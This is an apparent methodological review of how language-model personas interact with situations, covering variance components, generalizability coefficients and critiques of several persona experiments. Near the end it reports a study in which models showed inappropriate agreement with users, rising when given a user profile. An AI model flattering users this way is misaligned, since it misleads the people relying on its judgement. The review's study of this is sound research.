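To show that an interaction is negligible, the researcher needs an equivalence bound, which is the largest interaction that would be too small to matter. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) used a region of ±1 percentage point to compare the accuracy of two ways of combining human and AI judgements. For the extraverted assistant, a company might decide that a difference of less than 0.3 points between situations would go unnoticed. If the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −0.3 and 0.3, the interaction is negligible by that standard. The interval is 90 per cent because the procedure uses two one-sided tests at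 the 5 per cent level, one for each bound. With the same estimate of −0.1 and a standard error of 0.08, the interval runs from −0.23 to 0.03, so the interaction counts as negligible.

The researcher must choose the bound before seeing the data, since almost any result passes if the bound is wide enough. The bound also needs a stated scale, because an interaction can be negligible in log odds and large in percentage points. A narrower bound requires a larger experiment. For an 80 per cent chance of passing when the true interaction is zero, the standard error must be no more than the bound divided by 2.9, or about 0.10 for a bound of 0.3. Under the earlier planning assumptions, 1,000 calls achieve this only if they cover more than 50 scenarios per type.

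## Dividing the variation among persona, situation and their combination

Describing how persona and situation interact takes one number when there are two of each but 81 independent numbers (9 × 9) when there are ten of each, so it is easier to summarise how much the interactions vary. A *variance component* is the part of the variation in scores that comes from one factor or one combination of factors. Comparing the components shows whether an assistant's behaviour depends mostly on its persona, on its situation or on how the two combine.

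### Estimating the components

Start with one persona in one situation. Lakey (2016), in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, defines the interaction effect for a person in a situation, and the same definition works for personas:

interaction effect = score in this situation − persona's average − situation's average + overall average

Suppose extraversion scores average 3.4 overall, a librarian persona averages 2.6, and negotiations average 3.0 across all personas. Without an interaction, the librarian would score 2.6 + 3.0 − 3.4 = 2.2 in negotiations. If it scores 2.9, the interaction effect for the librarian in negotiations is +0.7.

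The interaction component is the variance of these effects, and the persona component is the variance of the personas' averages. Both would be too large if the analyst calculated them directly from the data, because observed averages also contain noise. The usual remedy is to subtract one mean square from another. This invented example has ten personas, ten situations and two samples of each combination:

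| Source | Mean square | Calculation | Variance component | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 6.50 | (6.50 − 0.50) / 20 | 0.30 | 40% |
| Situation | 3.50 | (3.50 − 0.50) / 20 | 0.15 | 20% |
| Persona × situation | 0.50 | (0.50 − 0.10) / 2 | 0.20 | 27% |
| Noise | 0.10 | | 0.10 | 13% |

The divisors are the numbers of samples behind each average: 20 for a persona, 20 for a situation and two for a combination. With only one sample of each combination, the last two rows would merge, and a persona's particular reaction to a situation would be indistinguishable from randomness. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, describe the two as confounded in that case.

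Estimates of variance components can be very imprecise, which Shavelson and Webb call the Achilles heel of the method. By their formula, the persona component of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.15, because it comes from only ten personas. With three personas, the standard error would be about 0.33, which is larger than the estimate. The interaction component of 0.20 is estimated more precisely, with a standard error of 0.04, because all 100 combinations contribute to it. Estimating how much personas differ in general therefore requires more personas, and further samples from the same few will hardly help.

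A variance estimate can also be negative, although a true variance cannot. This happens when the interaction's mean square is smaller than the noise by chance. A common solution is to replace the negative estimate with zero, which biases the results slightly.

### How well a test ranks personas

Variance components are the basis of generalizability theory, which Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues (1972) developed for psychological tests in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. They assumed that a tester is rarely interested in one particular set of questions on one day. Other questions and days would have served equally well, so the ideal score would be the person's average over all of them. The theory estimates how closely an observed score matches that average.

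Suppose every persona faces the same *n* situations, with *r* samples in each. The coefficient for ranking the personas is

coefficient = *V*ₚ / (*V*ₚ + *V*ₚₛ/*n* + *V*ₑ/(*nr*))

where *V*ₚ is the persona component, *V*ₚₛ the persona-by-situation component and *V*ₑ the noise. It runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the correlation to expect between the personas' averages in this test and their averages in another test with *n* new situations.

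With the components from the example, 20 runs in a single situation give

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10/20) = 0.59

and two runs in each of ten situations give

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20/10 + 0.10/20) = 0.92

Both tests use 20 runs per persona and reduce the noise equally. But the first test cannot reduce the interaction, so even an unlimited number of runs in one situation would give only 0.60. One run in each of nine situations gives 0.90. If *r* is 1, the formula is again the Spearman-Brown formula, this time averaging over situations.

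Using more tasks has the same advantage in tests of people. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment* reports an assessment in which the person-by-task variance component (.493) was larger than the person component (.298). Five tasks with three raters each gave a coefficient of .73, while ten tasks with one rater each gave .82 with a third fewer ratings.

The conversation partner can matter as much as the task. Shavelson and Webb describe a study in which two interviewers each spoke to 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters scored the survivors' anxiety. The variance component was 1.84 for survivors and 1.82 for combinations of survivor and interviewer. The coefficient was .56, and an unlimited number of raters would have raised it only to .67. An evaluation that uses the same simulated customer in every negotiation could have this weakness too, and adding judge models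 would not fix it.

### Three variations on the coefficient

The formula omits the situation component because a difficult situation affects every persona's score without changing their ranking. The component does matter if a company wants to know whether a persona's average is above a fixed level, such as 3 out of 5. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, calls the error in this case absolute rather than relative, and adds *V*ₛ/*n* to the denominator. In the example, this lowers the coefficient from 0.92 to 0.88 with ten situations and from 0.59 to 0.46 with one.

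A second change applies when the situations in the test are the only ones of interest. A persona's particular reactions to them are then part of what the company wants to measure, so *V*ₚₛ/*n* moves into the numerator as well. For 20 runs in one situation,

(0.30 + 0.20) / (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.005) = 0.99

The same data therefore give a coefficient of 0.59 for situations in general and 0.99 for this situation alone. In Brennan's example of a writing test with three essay topics and two raters, the coefficient rises from .74 to .88 when the analysis treats the topics as fixed. Readers cannot interpret a coefficient unless the paper specifies which version it used.

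The third variation separates types of situation from the scenarios that represent them. Suppose that, of the interaction component of 0.20, 0.12 comes from reactions to a type, such as negotiation, and 0.08 from reactions to particular scenarios. Ten negotiation scenarios with two runs each give

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.12 + 0.08/10 + 0.10/20) = 0.69

whereas two scenarios from each of five types give

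0.30 / (0.30 + 0.12/5 + 0.08/10 + 0.10/20) = 0.89

Only the 0.12 corresponds to the if-then patterns that Mischel and Shoda described. A researcher who wants to measure those patterns instead of averaging them out should use many scenarios of each type.

### Endler and Hunt's studies of anxiety

In the original theory, a person's unusual reaction to one test question counts as error. In the early 1960s, when Norman Endler, J. McVicker Hunt and Cronbach were all at the University of Illinois, Endler and Hunt realised that the same calculation could measure something psychologists cared about, a person's unusual reaction to a particular situation. They replaced the questions with situations, such as starting a long car journey, standing up to speak to a large group or receiving a summons from the police, and asked people how anxious each would make them.

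According to Lakey, interactions between persons and situations accounted for 17 per cent of the variance in responses to the S-R Inventory of Anxiousness across 22 samples, compared with 8 per cent for persons and 7 per cent for situations. For example, some people were anxious about speeches but calm about the police, and others were the reverse. Much of the remaining variance came from sources such as the kind of reaction the questionnaire asked about, which also varied.

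Researchers later found similar interactions for the Big Five. In one study of Dutch and Italian students, persons, situations and their interaction each accounted for about 12 per cent of the variance. In another study of Dutch students, which added peer ratings, persons and the interaction each accounted for about 20 per cent.

Results like Endler and Hunt's gave psychologists a third position in the person-situation debate. Kenneth Bowers argued in 1973 that explanations based on situations alone had neglected the person, and proposed an interactionist account as an alternative to both camps. Krahé (1990), in *Situation cognition and coherence in personality*, describes Bowers's argument that showing that a situation changes behaviour does not explain how, just as seeing an apple fall when released does not explain the fall without a theory of gravity. The same argument applies to variance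 components. A large interaction component shows that personas react differently to the same situations, but explaining the difference would require identifying what each persona responds to.

### Why the shares depend on the sample

Golding and others objected in 1975 to any comparison of these percentages, arguing that the shares depend on which persons and situations a researcher includes. *The appropriateness of using the S-R Inventory of Anxiousness* makes the same objection to Endler and Hunt's questionnaire, whose situations were not randomly selected.

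If the researcher in the invented experiment above replaced the ten situations with more varied ones, from a children's party to a bankruptcy hearing, the situation component might rise from 0.15 to 0.90. If nothing else changed, the persona share would fall from 40 to 20 per cent, even though the personas differed as much as before. The persona share also depends on the choice of personas. With the original situations, moving every persona twice as far from the average would quadruple the persona component to 1.20 and raise its share to 73 per cent.

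Lakey's review gives an example of the shares changing with the type of situation. When members of a therapy group were the "situations" and each person rated how anxious each of the others made them, the interaction accounted for 37 per cent of the variance in anxiety, persons for 15 per cent and situations for 3 per cent. The participants and method also differed from Endler and Hunt's, so the type of situation may not be the only cause.

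A measure can be reliable even when persons account for only a small share of its variance. *Trait and other sources of variance in the S-R inventory of anxiousness* (1975) reports that the inventory had a reliability of .95 although only 5 per cent of its variance came from persons. Suppose persons account for 5 per cent of the variance, differences between questions for 55 per cent, and effects specific to one person on one question for 40 per cent. The 55 per cent doesn't affect how persons rank, and averaging over 150 questions shrinks the 40 per cent, so the reliability is 5 / (5 + 40/150) = .95. The paper concludes that researchers should leave variance from situations out of the total when they calculate the share due to persons.

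The coefficient for ranking avoids that problem, but it still depends on which personas are chosen. With 20 runs in one situation, quadrupling the persona component raises the coefficient from 0.59 to 0.85. Omega squared also depends on which personas and situations are chosen. It is therefore best to report the components, in squared scale points, alongside the shares, and to explain how the personas and situations were selected.

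### Personas of deliberately different strength

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) found that persona accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation. They gave seven models (gpt-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) a cue for high, moderate or low symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), or no cue. Each cue came in three formats, and they ran each combination 50 times. The model described a typical workday and completed an ADHD questionnaire, and three judge models rated the description without seeing the cue. Questionnaire scores and judge ratings both ran from 0 to 36. The table shows averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

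| Cue | Questionnaire | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.70 (4.45) | 2.19 (1.75) |
| Low | 1.22 (1.51) | 0.35 (1.88) |
| Moderate | 18.50 (3.99) | 15.60 (3.82) |
| High | 29.00 (2.59) | 20.00 (2.71) |

Persona accounted for 92.3 per cent of the variance in questionnaire scores and 89.5 per cent in judges' ratings. Differences between models accounted for 0.3 and 2.6 per cent respectively, and the format of the cue accounted for less than 1 per cent. About 7 per cent remained unexplained.

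The result is good evidence that the cues worked and that repeated runs gave similar scores. But the size of the share depends on which cues the researchers chose, and theirs covered most of the scale. A rough calculation from the table's averages and standard deviations gives 90 per cent for the questionnaire, close to the published figure. With only the uncued and moderate conditions, the share would be about 17 per cent, and with only the low and high cues, about 98 per cent. For the judges' ratings, comparing only the uncued and low conditions would give about 20 per cent. These figures don't apply to personas in general. They also can't be used to compare persona with situation, because the task was the same in every run.

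The statistical model also had no interaction terms, so it could not separate the effects of combining persona and format from noise. At least one of these effects looks large. When the cue described the traits in words, the high cue raised the questionnaire score by 7.1 points more than the moderate one (28.2 against 21.1). When the cue gave the traits as ratings on a scale, the difference was 15.0 points (30.1 against 15.1). Format had almost no main effect, partly because changing it moved the moderate and high scores in opposite directions.

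The closest thing to a situational factor was conversation length. In a second experiment, each model talked to a neutral partner for 18 turns, and the judges rated it after turns 6, 12 and 18. Between the first and last ratings, the high persona's score fell from 17.5 to 14.0 and the moderate persona's from 13.2 to 10.8, while scores with the low cue and no cue rose slightly. The questionnaire scores barely changed. Turn number accounted for only 1.3 per cent of the variance in judges' ratings, but that is its effect averaged over all four conditions. The change over turns differed by persona, which is an interaction, and the analysis again had no separate term for it.

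This pattern may have explanations other than the personas fading. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues note that the conversation may have drifted away from topics relevant to ADHD, and that judges may rate a long transcript differently from a short one. The low persona's score was also already near the minimum, so it could hardly fall.

### Models and words

Kriegmair and Wulff, in *Machine individuality*, estimated an interaction component, but for combinations of model and word. They asked ten open models to rate 107,083 words on 14 scales, including how exciting, concrete, funny or masculine each word was. The models ranged from phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, to Qwen3-235B, and included both gpt-oss models and Gemma 3 27B. Each model rated each word five times on each scale at a temperature of 1, which produced 74.9 million valid ratings.

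For each scale, the researchers described the rating of word *i* by model *j* on repetition *k* as

*y*ᵢⱼₖ = μ + τᵢ + βⱼ + ιᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | Average of all ratings |
| τᵢ | How much higher or lower the models in general rate this word |
| βⱼ | This model's tendency to give high or low ratings to every word |
| ιᵢⱼ | This model's particular reaction to this word |
| εᵢⱼₖ | Variation when the model rates the word again |

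Suppose that models on average rate the excitement of "storm" at 6, and that one model's ratings are typically half a point higher than the others'. We would expect that model to rate "storm" at 6.5. If it averages 8 over many repetitions, the extra 1.5 points are its particular reaction to "storm".

On average across the 14 scales, differences between words that the models agreed on accounted for 32.1 per cent of the variance, and the interaction between model and word accounted for 16.9 per cent. General rating tendencies and noise accounted for the rest, about half. The interaction ranged from 4.8 per cent for how positive a word is to 34.0 per cent for how masculine or feminine it is.

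The fitting procedure might find some interaction even in data that contained none, so the researchers checked with a parametric bootstrap, a test that uses simulated data:

1. They took the estimated variances of the word effects, the model effects and the noise.
2. They used these to generate a new set of ratings of the same size, with no interaction.
3. They fitted the full equation, including the interaction, to the simulated ratings.
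4. They repeated this 100 times for each scale.

The interaction accounted for less than 0.033 per cent of the variation in every simulation and at least 4.8 per cent in the real data, so chance is not a plausible explanation for it. But with more than five million ratings per scale, even a trivial interaction would have passed this test, so the size of the interaction matters more than its statistical significance.

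The reactions also formed a pattern. When the researchers predicted each model's reactions on one scale from reactions on the other 13, the model's own reactions explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much of the variance as other models' reactions did, depending on the model.

Some response bias could remain, because the term βⱼ removes a constant preference for high or low numbers but not a habit of using the ends of the scale. A model with that habit would rate exciting words higher and dull words lower than other models do, and the equation would count both differences as particular reactions.

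The interaction here is between models and single words. The models had no persona cues, and a single word is at most a very reduced situation. The study shows that models can differ in specific reactions that an average would hide. This may help explain why differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variance in Zierahn and colleagues' questionnaire scores. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the reactions persist when the words appear in context. To study personas, an experimenter could use the same equation with personas in place of models and scenarios in place of words.

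The meaning of an interaction also depends on the outcome being measured. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons, then divided up the variation in the squared gap between each rating and how much the teacher's pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15 per cent of the variation in this error. An interaction between model and transcript in such data would mean that some models misjudge particular lessons more than others do, not that the models differ in character.

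### Personas based on real people

Many researchers use personas to predict how particular people would answer a survey. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) used variance components to find which part of people's answers these personas capture. Its main data came from 2,057 people who answered 49 survey questions twice, about four weeks apart.

The researchers first subtracted the average answer to each question. They then divided the remaining variance into three parts:

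- 6.4 per cent came from stable differences between people across all questions, such as a tendency to give high answers.
- 54.8 per cent came from stable reactions of particular people to particular questions.
- 38.8 per cent was noise, meaning that it changed between the two occasions.

The stable reactions, the human counterpart of an interaction component, were more than eight times as large as the general differences between people. The repeated answers made it possible to separate these reactions from noise.

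GPT-4.1-mini then answered the same questions in the role of each person. Each persona contained detailed records of the person's demographics, personality, cognitive tests and economic preferences, but not their answers to these questions. The model recovered about a third of the general differences between people but only about 10 per cent of the stable person-by-question reactions. The person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent.

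The 58 per cent shows that these reactions are predictable, but it is a very demanding standard for a persona because the earlier answer already contains the information being predicted. A fairer comparison is a simple regression that used the same records and was fitted to other participants' answers to the question. It explained 15.4 per cent of the variance left after removing the question averages, compared with 5.3 per cent for the language model. The records therefore contained useful information that the model did not use, although the model had no answers to learn from.

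A usual accuracy score would have hidden the problem. GPT-4.1-mini scored 72.7 out of 100 for accuracy, lower than the 75.6 obtained by predicting the average answer for everyone, with no persona. Without that baseline, 72.7 could seem respectable, because people scored only 81.6 when they reproduced their own answers.

In a second dataset, Ahn and colleagues compared increasingly detailed personas. GPT-4.1's predictions explained 0.1 per cent of the variance around the question averages with an empty persona, 2.2 per cent with demographics and 4.4 per cent with the full record. The 4.4 per cent fell almost to zero when the researchers swapped the predictions between participants, so the model was using information about the individual. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the other models tested did no better than GPT-4.1.

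The relevance of a persona's details seems to matter more than their number. GPT-4.1-mini recovered person-by-question reactions amounting to 13.4 per cent of the variance on ten policy questions, compared with 0.4 per cent on 29 other questions, even though people's reactions were about equally stable in both sets. The personas may have contained more information about political views, or the model may have been better at using that information.

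Training the models on people's answers made them worse at reproducing how individual people react to particular questions. In the second dataset, training widened the spread of GPT-4.1's answers from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread, which would look like an improvement if only the size of the variance were checked. But the share of variance from recovered person-by-question reactions fell from 4.3 to 1.7 per cent.

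The interaction in this study is between human respondents and survey questions, so the 10 per cent measures how faithfully a persona copies a particular person's reactions, not how strongly or consistently the model's personas react to different questions. A simulated person could give the same distinctive answers in every run, and so have a large and reliable interaction component, yet resemble the real person no more than a stranger does.

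## What experiments that cross persona and situation have found

A factorial experiment on personas does not always test how persona and situation combine. *Personality at Scale* is an early example from 2024, in which Tosato, Lemay and colleagues gave a Big Five questionnaire to Llama, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models playing seven characters, including a helpful assistant, a Buddhist monk and a person with depression. The factors in their analysis of variance were model family, persona and trait. The interaction between persona and trait was the largest effect, at 26 per cent of the variance, which means that the characters had different profiles. The monk, for example, scored high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism. But a trait is something the questionnaire measures, not a situation the model faces, so this interaction doesn't show how any persona reacts to a change in situation.

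### Traits, roles and styles in GPT-5.2

*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* tests that directly. GPT-5.2 wrote ten-turn conversations in which one speaker's prompt combined three factors:

- The persona cue was either absent or a list of adjectives for one high trait, such as "anxious, self-pitying, tense, touchy, unstable, and worrying" for neuroticism.
- The role was a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer there.
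- The expressive style was unspecified, "as emotional as possible" or "as rational as possible".

The six cues, three roles and three styles make 54 conditions. The experiment produced 20 dialogues per condition in each language, or 1,080 in English and 1,080 in Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the speaker on each trait from 1 to 5.

The first analysis covers the English dialogues with no style instruction. For each trait, it uses 120 dialogues to compare the uncued speaker with the speaker cued for that trait in all three roles. The table shows omega squared, the estimated share of the variance.

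| Trait | Persona cue | Role | Cue × role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .254 | .424 | .122 |
| Conscientiousness | .134 | .171 | .200 |
| Extraversion | .291 | .245 | .000 |
| Agreeableness | .053 | .077 | .019 |
| Neuroticism | .926 | .031 | .009 |

Cue and role both affected extraversion, and their effects were additive. For conscientiousness, the interaction between cue and role was larger than either main effect, so the cue's average effect would poorly predict its effect in any single role. Neuroticism depended almost entirely on the cue.

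Some of this contrast may come from how the experiment measured the traits. The judge's instructions defined each trait in a few words, and for four of the five traits the cue contained at least one of those words ("anxious" for neuroticism, "energetic" and "assertive" for extraversion). The agreeableness cue contained none and had the smallest effect, probably in part because the assistant was already pleasant without a cue. Agreeableness was also the trait on which a second judge, o3-mini, agreed least with Gemini. Their scores correlated at .50, compared with .90 for neuroticism.

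A second analysis covers only the chat role and tests style in place of role. Style accounted for 64 per cent of the variance in conscientiousness and 45 per cent in agreeableness, far more than the cues for those traits (6.5 and 9.5 per cent). A pair of sample dialogues without persona cues suggests why, since one sentence about style changed both the topic and the speaker's apparent state of mind. The speaker told to be emotional said it felt overwhelmed and lonely, while the speaker told to be rational helped its partner schedule Monday's work.

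It is therefore debatable whether style belongs to the situation or the persona. In the analysis of all three factors, the conscientiousness cue alone accounts for 7 per cent of the variance in conscientiousness. If the style instruction counts as part of the persona, the persona accounts for 52 per cent.

### Why the largest interaction nearly disappears

The conscientiousness interaction of .200 applies only to dialogues without a style instruction. It falls to .018, about an eleventh of that size, when the analysis includes all three styles. The drop has two causes, and the published *F* values show roughly how much each contributes, assuming that the noise within conditions was similar in both analyses.

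The first is that omega squared is a share of the total variance, and the emotional and rational instructions roughly doubled that total for conscientiousness scores. That would have halved the interaction's share even if the interaction had stayed the same.

The second is that the interaction itself shrank by a factor of about 5.5. With three factors in the analysis, the cue-by-role interaction is an average over the styles, and the three-way interaction captures how it differs from one style to another. Together, the two steps give

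.200 / 2.0 / 5.5 ≈ .018

For conscientiousness, the three-way interaction between cue, role and style was .054, three times as large as the interaction between cue and role averaged over styles. About three quarters of the variation in how cue and role combined was therefore specific to particular styles, and much of it cancelled out in the average. For example, the emotional style lowered the conscientious persona's score in the chat but not in the shop.

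Adding the styles also changes the comparison between traits. The extraversion interaction rises from zero to .017, almost the same as the .018 for conscientiousness, so the sharpest contrast in the table above appears only when style is unspecified. The openness interaction is steadier, at .122 without a style instruction and .141 with all three styles, which makes it the experiment's best evidence for an interaction between persona and role. The paper presents average scores only as charts, so readers cannot easily convert these shares into points on the judge's scale.

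In the chat role, every speaker with the neuroticism cue scored the maximum of 5, regardless of style. The effect of style and the interaction between cue and style were therefore identical (*F* = 35.34, omega squared = .072 for both). Suppose, for example, that the uncued speaker averages 3.0 with the emotional style and 1.5 with each of the others, while the cued speaker always scores 5. The emotional style then adds 1.5 points for the uncued speaker and 0 for the cued one. The style effect is the average of those two differences, and the interaction is half the gap between them, so both equal 0.75.

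1. The emotional style puts the uncued speaker 1.0 above its own average of 2.0 and leaves the cued speaker exactly at its average.
2. The main effect of the emotional style is the mean of these two deviations, 0.5.
3. Each speaker differs from that mean by 0.5, which is the interaction.

The same holds for the other two styles, so the sums of squares are equal. The two published figures therefore report the same finding, that style changed how neurotic the uncued speaker seemed. The data cannot show whether style would also change how neurotic a neurotic persona seemed, because that persona's score was already at the top of the scale and the cue was strong enough to keep it there.

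Each condition had only one wording, with one list of adjectives per trait, one sentence per style and one scenario per role. Changing the role also changed the partner, the goal and the topic, since the customer had come to buy a microwave oven. The results therefore can't separate the effect of being a salesperson from the effect of discussing microwaves, and the researchers acknowledge that the role effects may partly reflect the task or the retail setting.

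Japanese dialogues gave broadly similar results, typically differing from the English averages by 0.30 to 0.50 points depending on the trait. One of the two largest gaps was for the neurotic salesperson with a rational style, who seemed calmer in Japanese. The judge used English instructions for both languages, so the gap could come from the judge as well as from GPT-5.2.

### High and low traits in four tasks

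Han and colleagues used cues for both low and high levels of each trait, which lets each trait vary more. Their agents made small talk, disputed a refund, rescued art and comforted a distressed partner. The judge model detected weaker differences between high and low personas in the dispute and the comforting task than in the small talk and the rescue.

The researchers conclude that context changes how personas express themselves, but they did not test the interaction between persona and context. They tested high against low personas within each task, then compared the results across tasks descriptively. They considered the size of the differences as well as their significance, but their analysis does not show that the differences between tasks exceed chance.

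The published agreement rates allow a rough check for two of the tasks. The first two columns show the agreement rate with the high cue minus the rate with the low cue, in percentage points.

| Trait | Refund dispute | Art rescue | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0 | +40 | +40 |
| Conscientiousness | +10 | −10 | −20 |
| Extraversion | −10 | +40 | +50 |
| Agreeableness | +20 | +20 | 0 |
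| Neuroticism | −10 | +60 | +70 |

With about ten dialogues per condition, the standard errors of these interactions are roughly 20 to 25 points. Only the neuroticism interaction would remain significant after correcting for testing five traits, and this calculation is approximate because the samples are so small.

The effect of neuroticism on concessions also seems to depend on the situation. Anxious buyers gave up less than 10 per cent of the refund for most of the dispute, yet in the rescue task anxious agents reached agreement far more often than calm ones. Perhaps an anxious agent resists an opponent but yields to a teammate, while an agent told to be "confident, secure, steady" keeps to its own ranking. That would be an if-then pattern of the kind Mischel and Shoda described, but it would have to recur in other disputes and joint decisions.

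A count of emotional words gave a very different result. Positive words made up 10.3 or 10.4 per cent of the agreeable agents' language in all four tasks, and 4.6 or 4.7 per cent of the disagreeable agents'. By this measure, the cue had the same effect in every task, with no interaction. This is hard to believe, because the same study's analysis of emotional tone found the dispute negative and the small talk positive. The word counts are therefore not good evidence that personas are stable across situations.

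### Personas before and after life events

A situation can also be something that has happened to the persona. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Personas Grow?*, built 100 personas by crossing two genders, five world regions and ten personality types, each very high or very low in one Big Five trait. Eleven models, including GPT-5.3-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each played every persona. In each run, the persona answered a 44-item questionnaire, reflected in the first person on one of 11 events, such as a promotion, a divorce or a chronic illness, and then answered the questionnaire again.

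Scores moved after most events, and about as often for traits without a clear human pattern as for traits that the event is known to change in people. The researchers counted a change of more than 0.1 points as movement. For traits with a known change, the typical share of personas that moved was between 44 and 84 per cent, depending on the model. For traits without a clear pattern, it was between 42 and 82 per cent. The models' overall pattern matched 14 of the 27 changes expected from human studies. All the models got retirement wrong. People tend to become less conscientious after they retire, but the simulated retirees usually became more conscientious.

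The design could show whether an introvert and an extravert react differently to the same event, but Wang and colleagues tested only gender and region as moderators. Neither made a reliable difference, and the typical spread of changes across the ten combinations of gender and region was 0.044 points.

Their figures do limit how large an interaction with personality type could be. For a given model, event and trait, the 100 personas' scores before the event typically had a standard deviation of about 0.7, and the changes in their scores had a standard deviation of 0.19. Differences in how the personas reacted could therefore account for a variance of at most 0.036, about 7 per cent of the 0.49 variance in starting scores. If the changes were unrelated to the starting scores, scores before and after an event would correlate at about .96.

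This resembles the classical assumption that people keep the same rank order in every situation, but the method makes that result more likely. The persona's description stayed in the prompt throughout, and the second questionnaire followed soon after the event, whereas years may pass between measurements in human studies. The researchers compare the model's spread of 0.19 with a human range of 0.5 to 0.8 and describe the personas' reactions as compressed, but they call the human range coarse.

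The changes in self-description also did not carry over to decisions. In a follow-up with eight models, including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.6, the personas also chose between actions in ten scenarios before and after each event. The correlation between changes in questionnaire scores and changes in these choices was no higher than .105 in any model. The event effects were still repeatable. Events changed the scores by 1.6 to 9 times as much as repeating the questionnaire did, and paraphrases of an event usually moved each trait in the same direction.

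### Trained preferences and opposing instructions

An instruction in the prompt may compete with a character that training has built into the model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *More Than Just Style*, using a benchmark called SPACE. They trained two versions of each of four open models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 7B), one to prefer "Thinking" and the other "Feeling", which are categories from the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, not the Big Five. A prompt could then ask for the opposite preference, for example by telling the Feeling version to decide by "objective logic and consistency". The training and the prompt are both persona cues, so their interaction shows how two cues combine. The situations are the tasks used to measure the result.

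Liu and colleagues report that the trained preference persisted under the opposing prompt in 73.9 per cent of 138 comparisons and reversed in the rest. But they count a preference as retained if training alone and training plus prompt shift behaviour in the same direction from that of the original, unprompted model. This can be misleading, as in a task where the model chooses between a machine it has seen pay out once and another it has seen three times. The table gives the percentage of choices for the less familiar machine before and after Feeling training.

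| Model | No prompt | Thinking prompt | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.3 → 31.3 (−43.0) | 78.6 → 66.3 (−12.3) | retained |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9 → 3.4 (−17.5) | 49.4 → 35.6 (−13.8) | reversed |

In Llama 3.2 3B, the prompt removed more than two thirds of the training effect, but the verdict is "retained" because 66.3 is still below the original 74.3. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the training effect remained, but the verdict is "reversed" because the prompt raised the scores of both versions and 35.6 is above the original 20.9. The interactions (30.7 and 3.7 points) describe these cases far better than the verdicts do.

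Comparisons in which either shift is exactly zero also count as retained in the published percentage. There were about 26 of these among the 138 comparisons, often because a model always made the same choice. Of the remaining comparisons, about 68 per cent were retained.

A fairer test of persistence compares the trained and original models under the same prompt. Liu and colleagues publish the figures for this comparison. On tasks that involve interpreting text, such as judging whether an indirect reply means yes or whether a news item is positive, these figures support the main claim more strongly than the researchers' own count does. Training shifted answers in the same direction with and without the opposing prompt in 41 of 42 comparisons, although many of the shifts were small. The evidence comes from small models, one training run per version and one wording of each prompt.

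Two further tests in SPACE vary the situation. In one, the models chose between gambles with and without a statement of each gamble's average payoff. Adding the statement changed the Thinking version's choices more often than the Feeling version's in all four models (82.5 against 50.0 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B). In the other, a buyer made offers of varying quality. The Feeling version walked away from low offers more often than the Thinking version, and in two models this gap narrowed as the offers improved.

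### When the persona belongs to the user

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave the model no persona cue in their sycophancy experiment. They varied the user's message across 210 combinations of subject, tactic, stakes and openness, and in some conditions they also gave the model a profile of the user. An interaction between the profile and the stakes is therefore an interaction between two situational factors.

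The profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 percentage points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Percentage points exaggerate how much the effect varied, because the models' rates without a profile already ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent.

The finding that the profile matters less after a long conversation also depends on the choice of scale. It is clear in percentage points but less certain in a model of the odds. In that model, the profile multiplied the odds of inappropriate agreement by 1.58. A long conversation multiplied that factor by 0.86 (95 per cent interval 0.72 to 1.03), and a conversation with the same user multiplied it by a further 0.87 (0.72 to 1.04). Both estimates suggest a weaker effect, but both intervals include 1, which would mean no change.

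One interaction has the same direction on either scale. A long conversation with the same user raised inappropriate agreement from 14.0 to 16.8 per cent when the final message signalled openness to disagreement, but only from 34.2 to 34.3 per cent when it signalled a closed mind. The earlier conversation apparently added little when the user was already pressing for agreement in the final message. Saturation is unlikely to explain the average result, because a rate of 34 per cent could still rise considerably, but it may matter in individual models.

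This design cannot show which kinds of user elicit the most agreement, because Claude 4.5 Opus wrote each message in the voice of one of 953 synthetic users. The researchers can compare responses to the same message with and without that user's profile, but not responses to the same message from an anxious user and a calm one.

### Do task-bound situations shrink persona differences?

Situation strength theory predicts that clear demands will shrink persona differences on every trait, while trait activation theory predicts that a task will shrink differences only on traits it gives the persona little chance to express.

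The GPT-5.2 experiment gives some support to the strength account. On a map that places conditions with similar Big Five profiles close together, every persona in the salesperson role except the neurotic one fell into a fairly tight cluster, as if the job had overridden the cues. But the map is exploratory, and the test for extraversion contradicts a general weakening of the cues. Without a style instruction, the extraversion cue had about the same effect on the salesperson and the customer as on the chat partner. The openness cue's effect depended heavily on the role. That fits the activation account better, since selling a microwave gives a speaker plenty of chances to be energetic and assertive but few to be imaginative.

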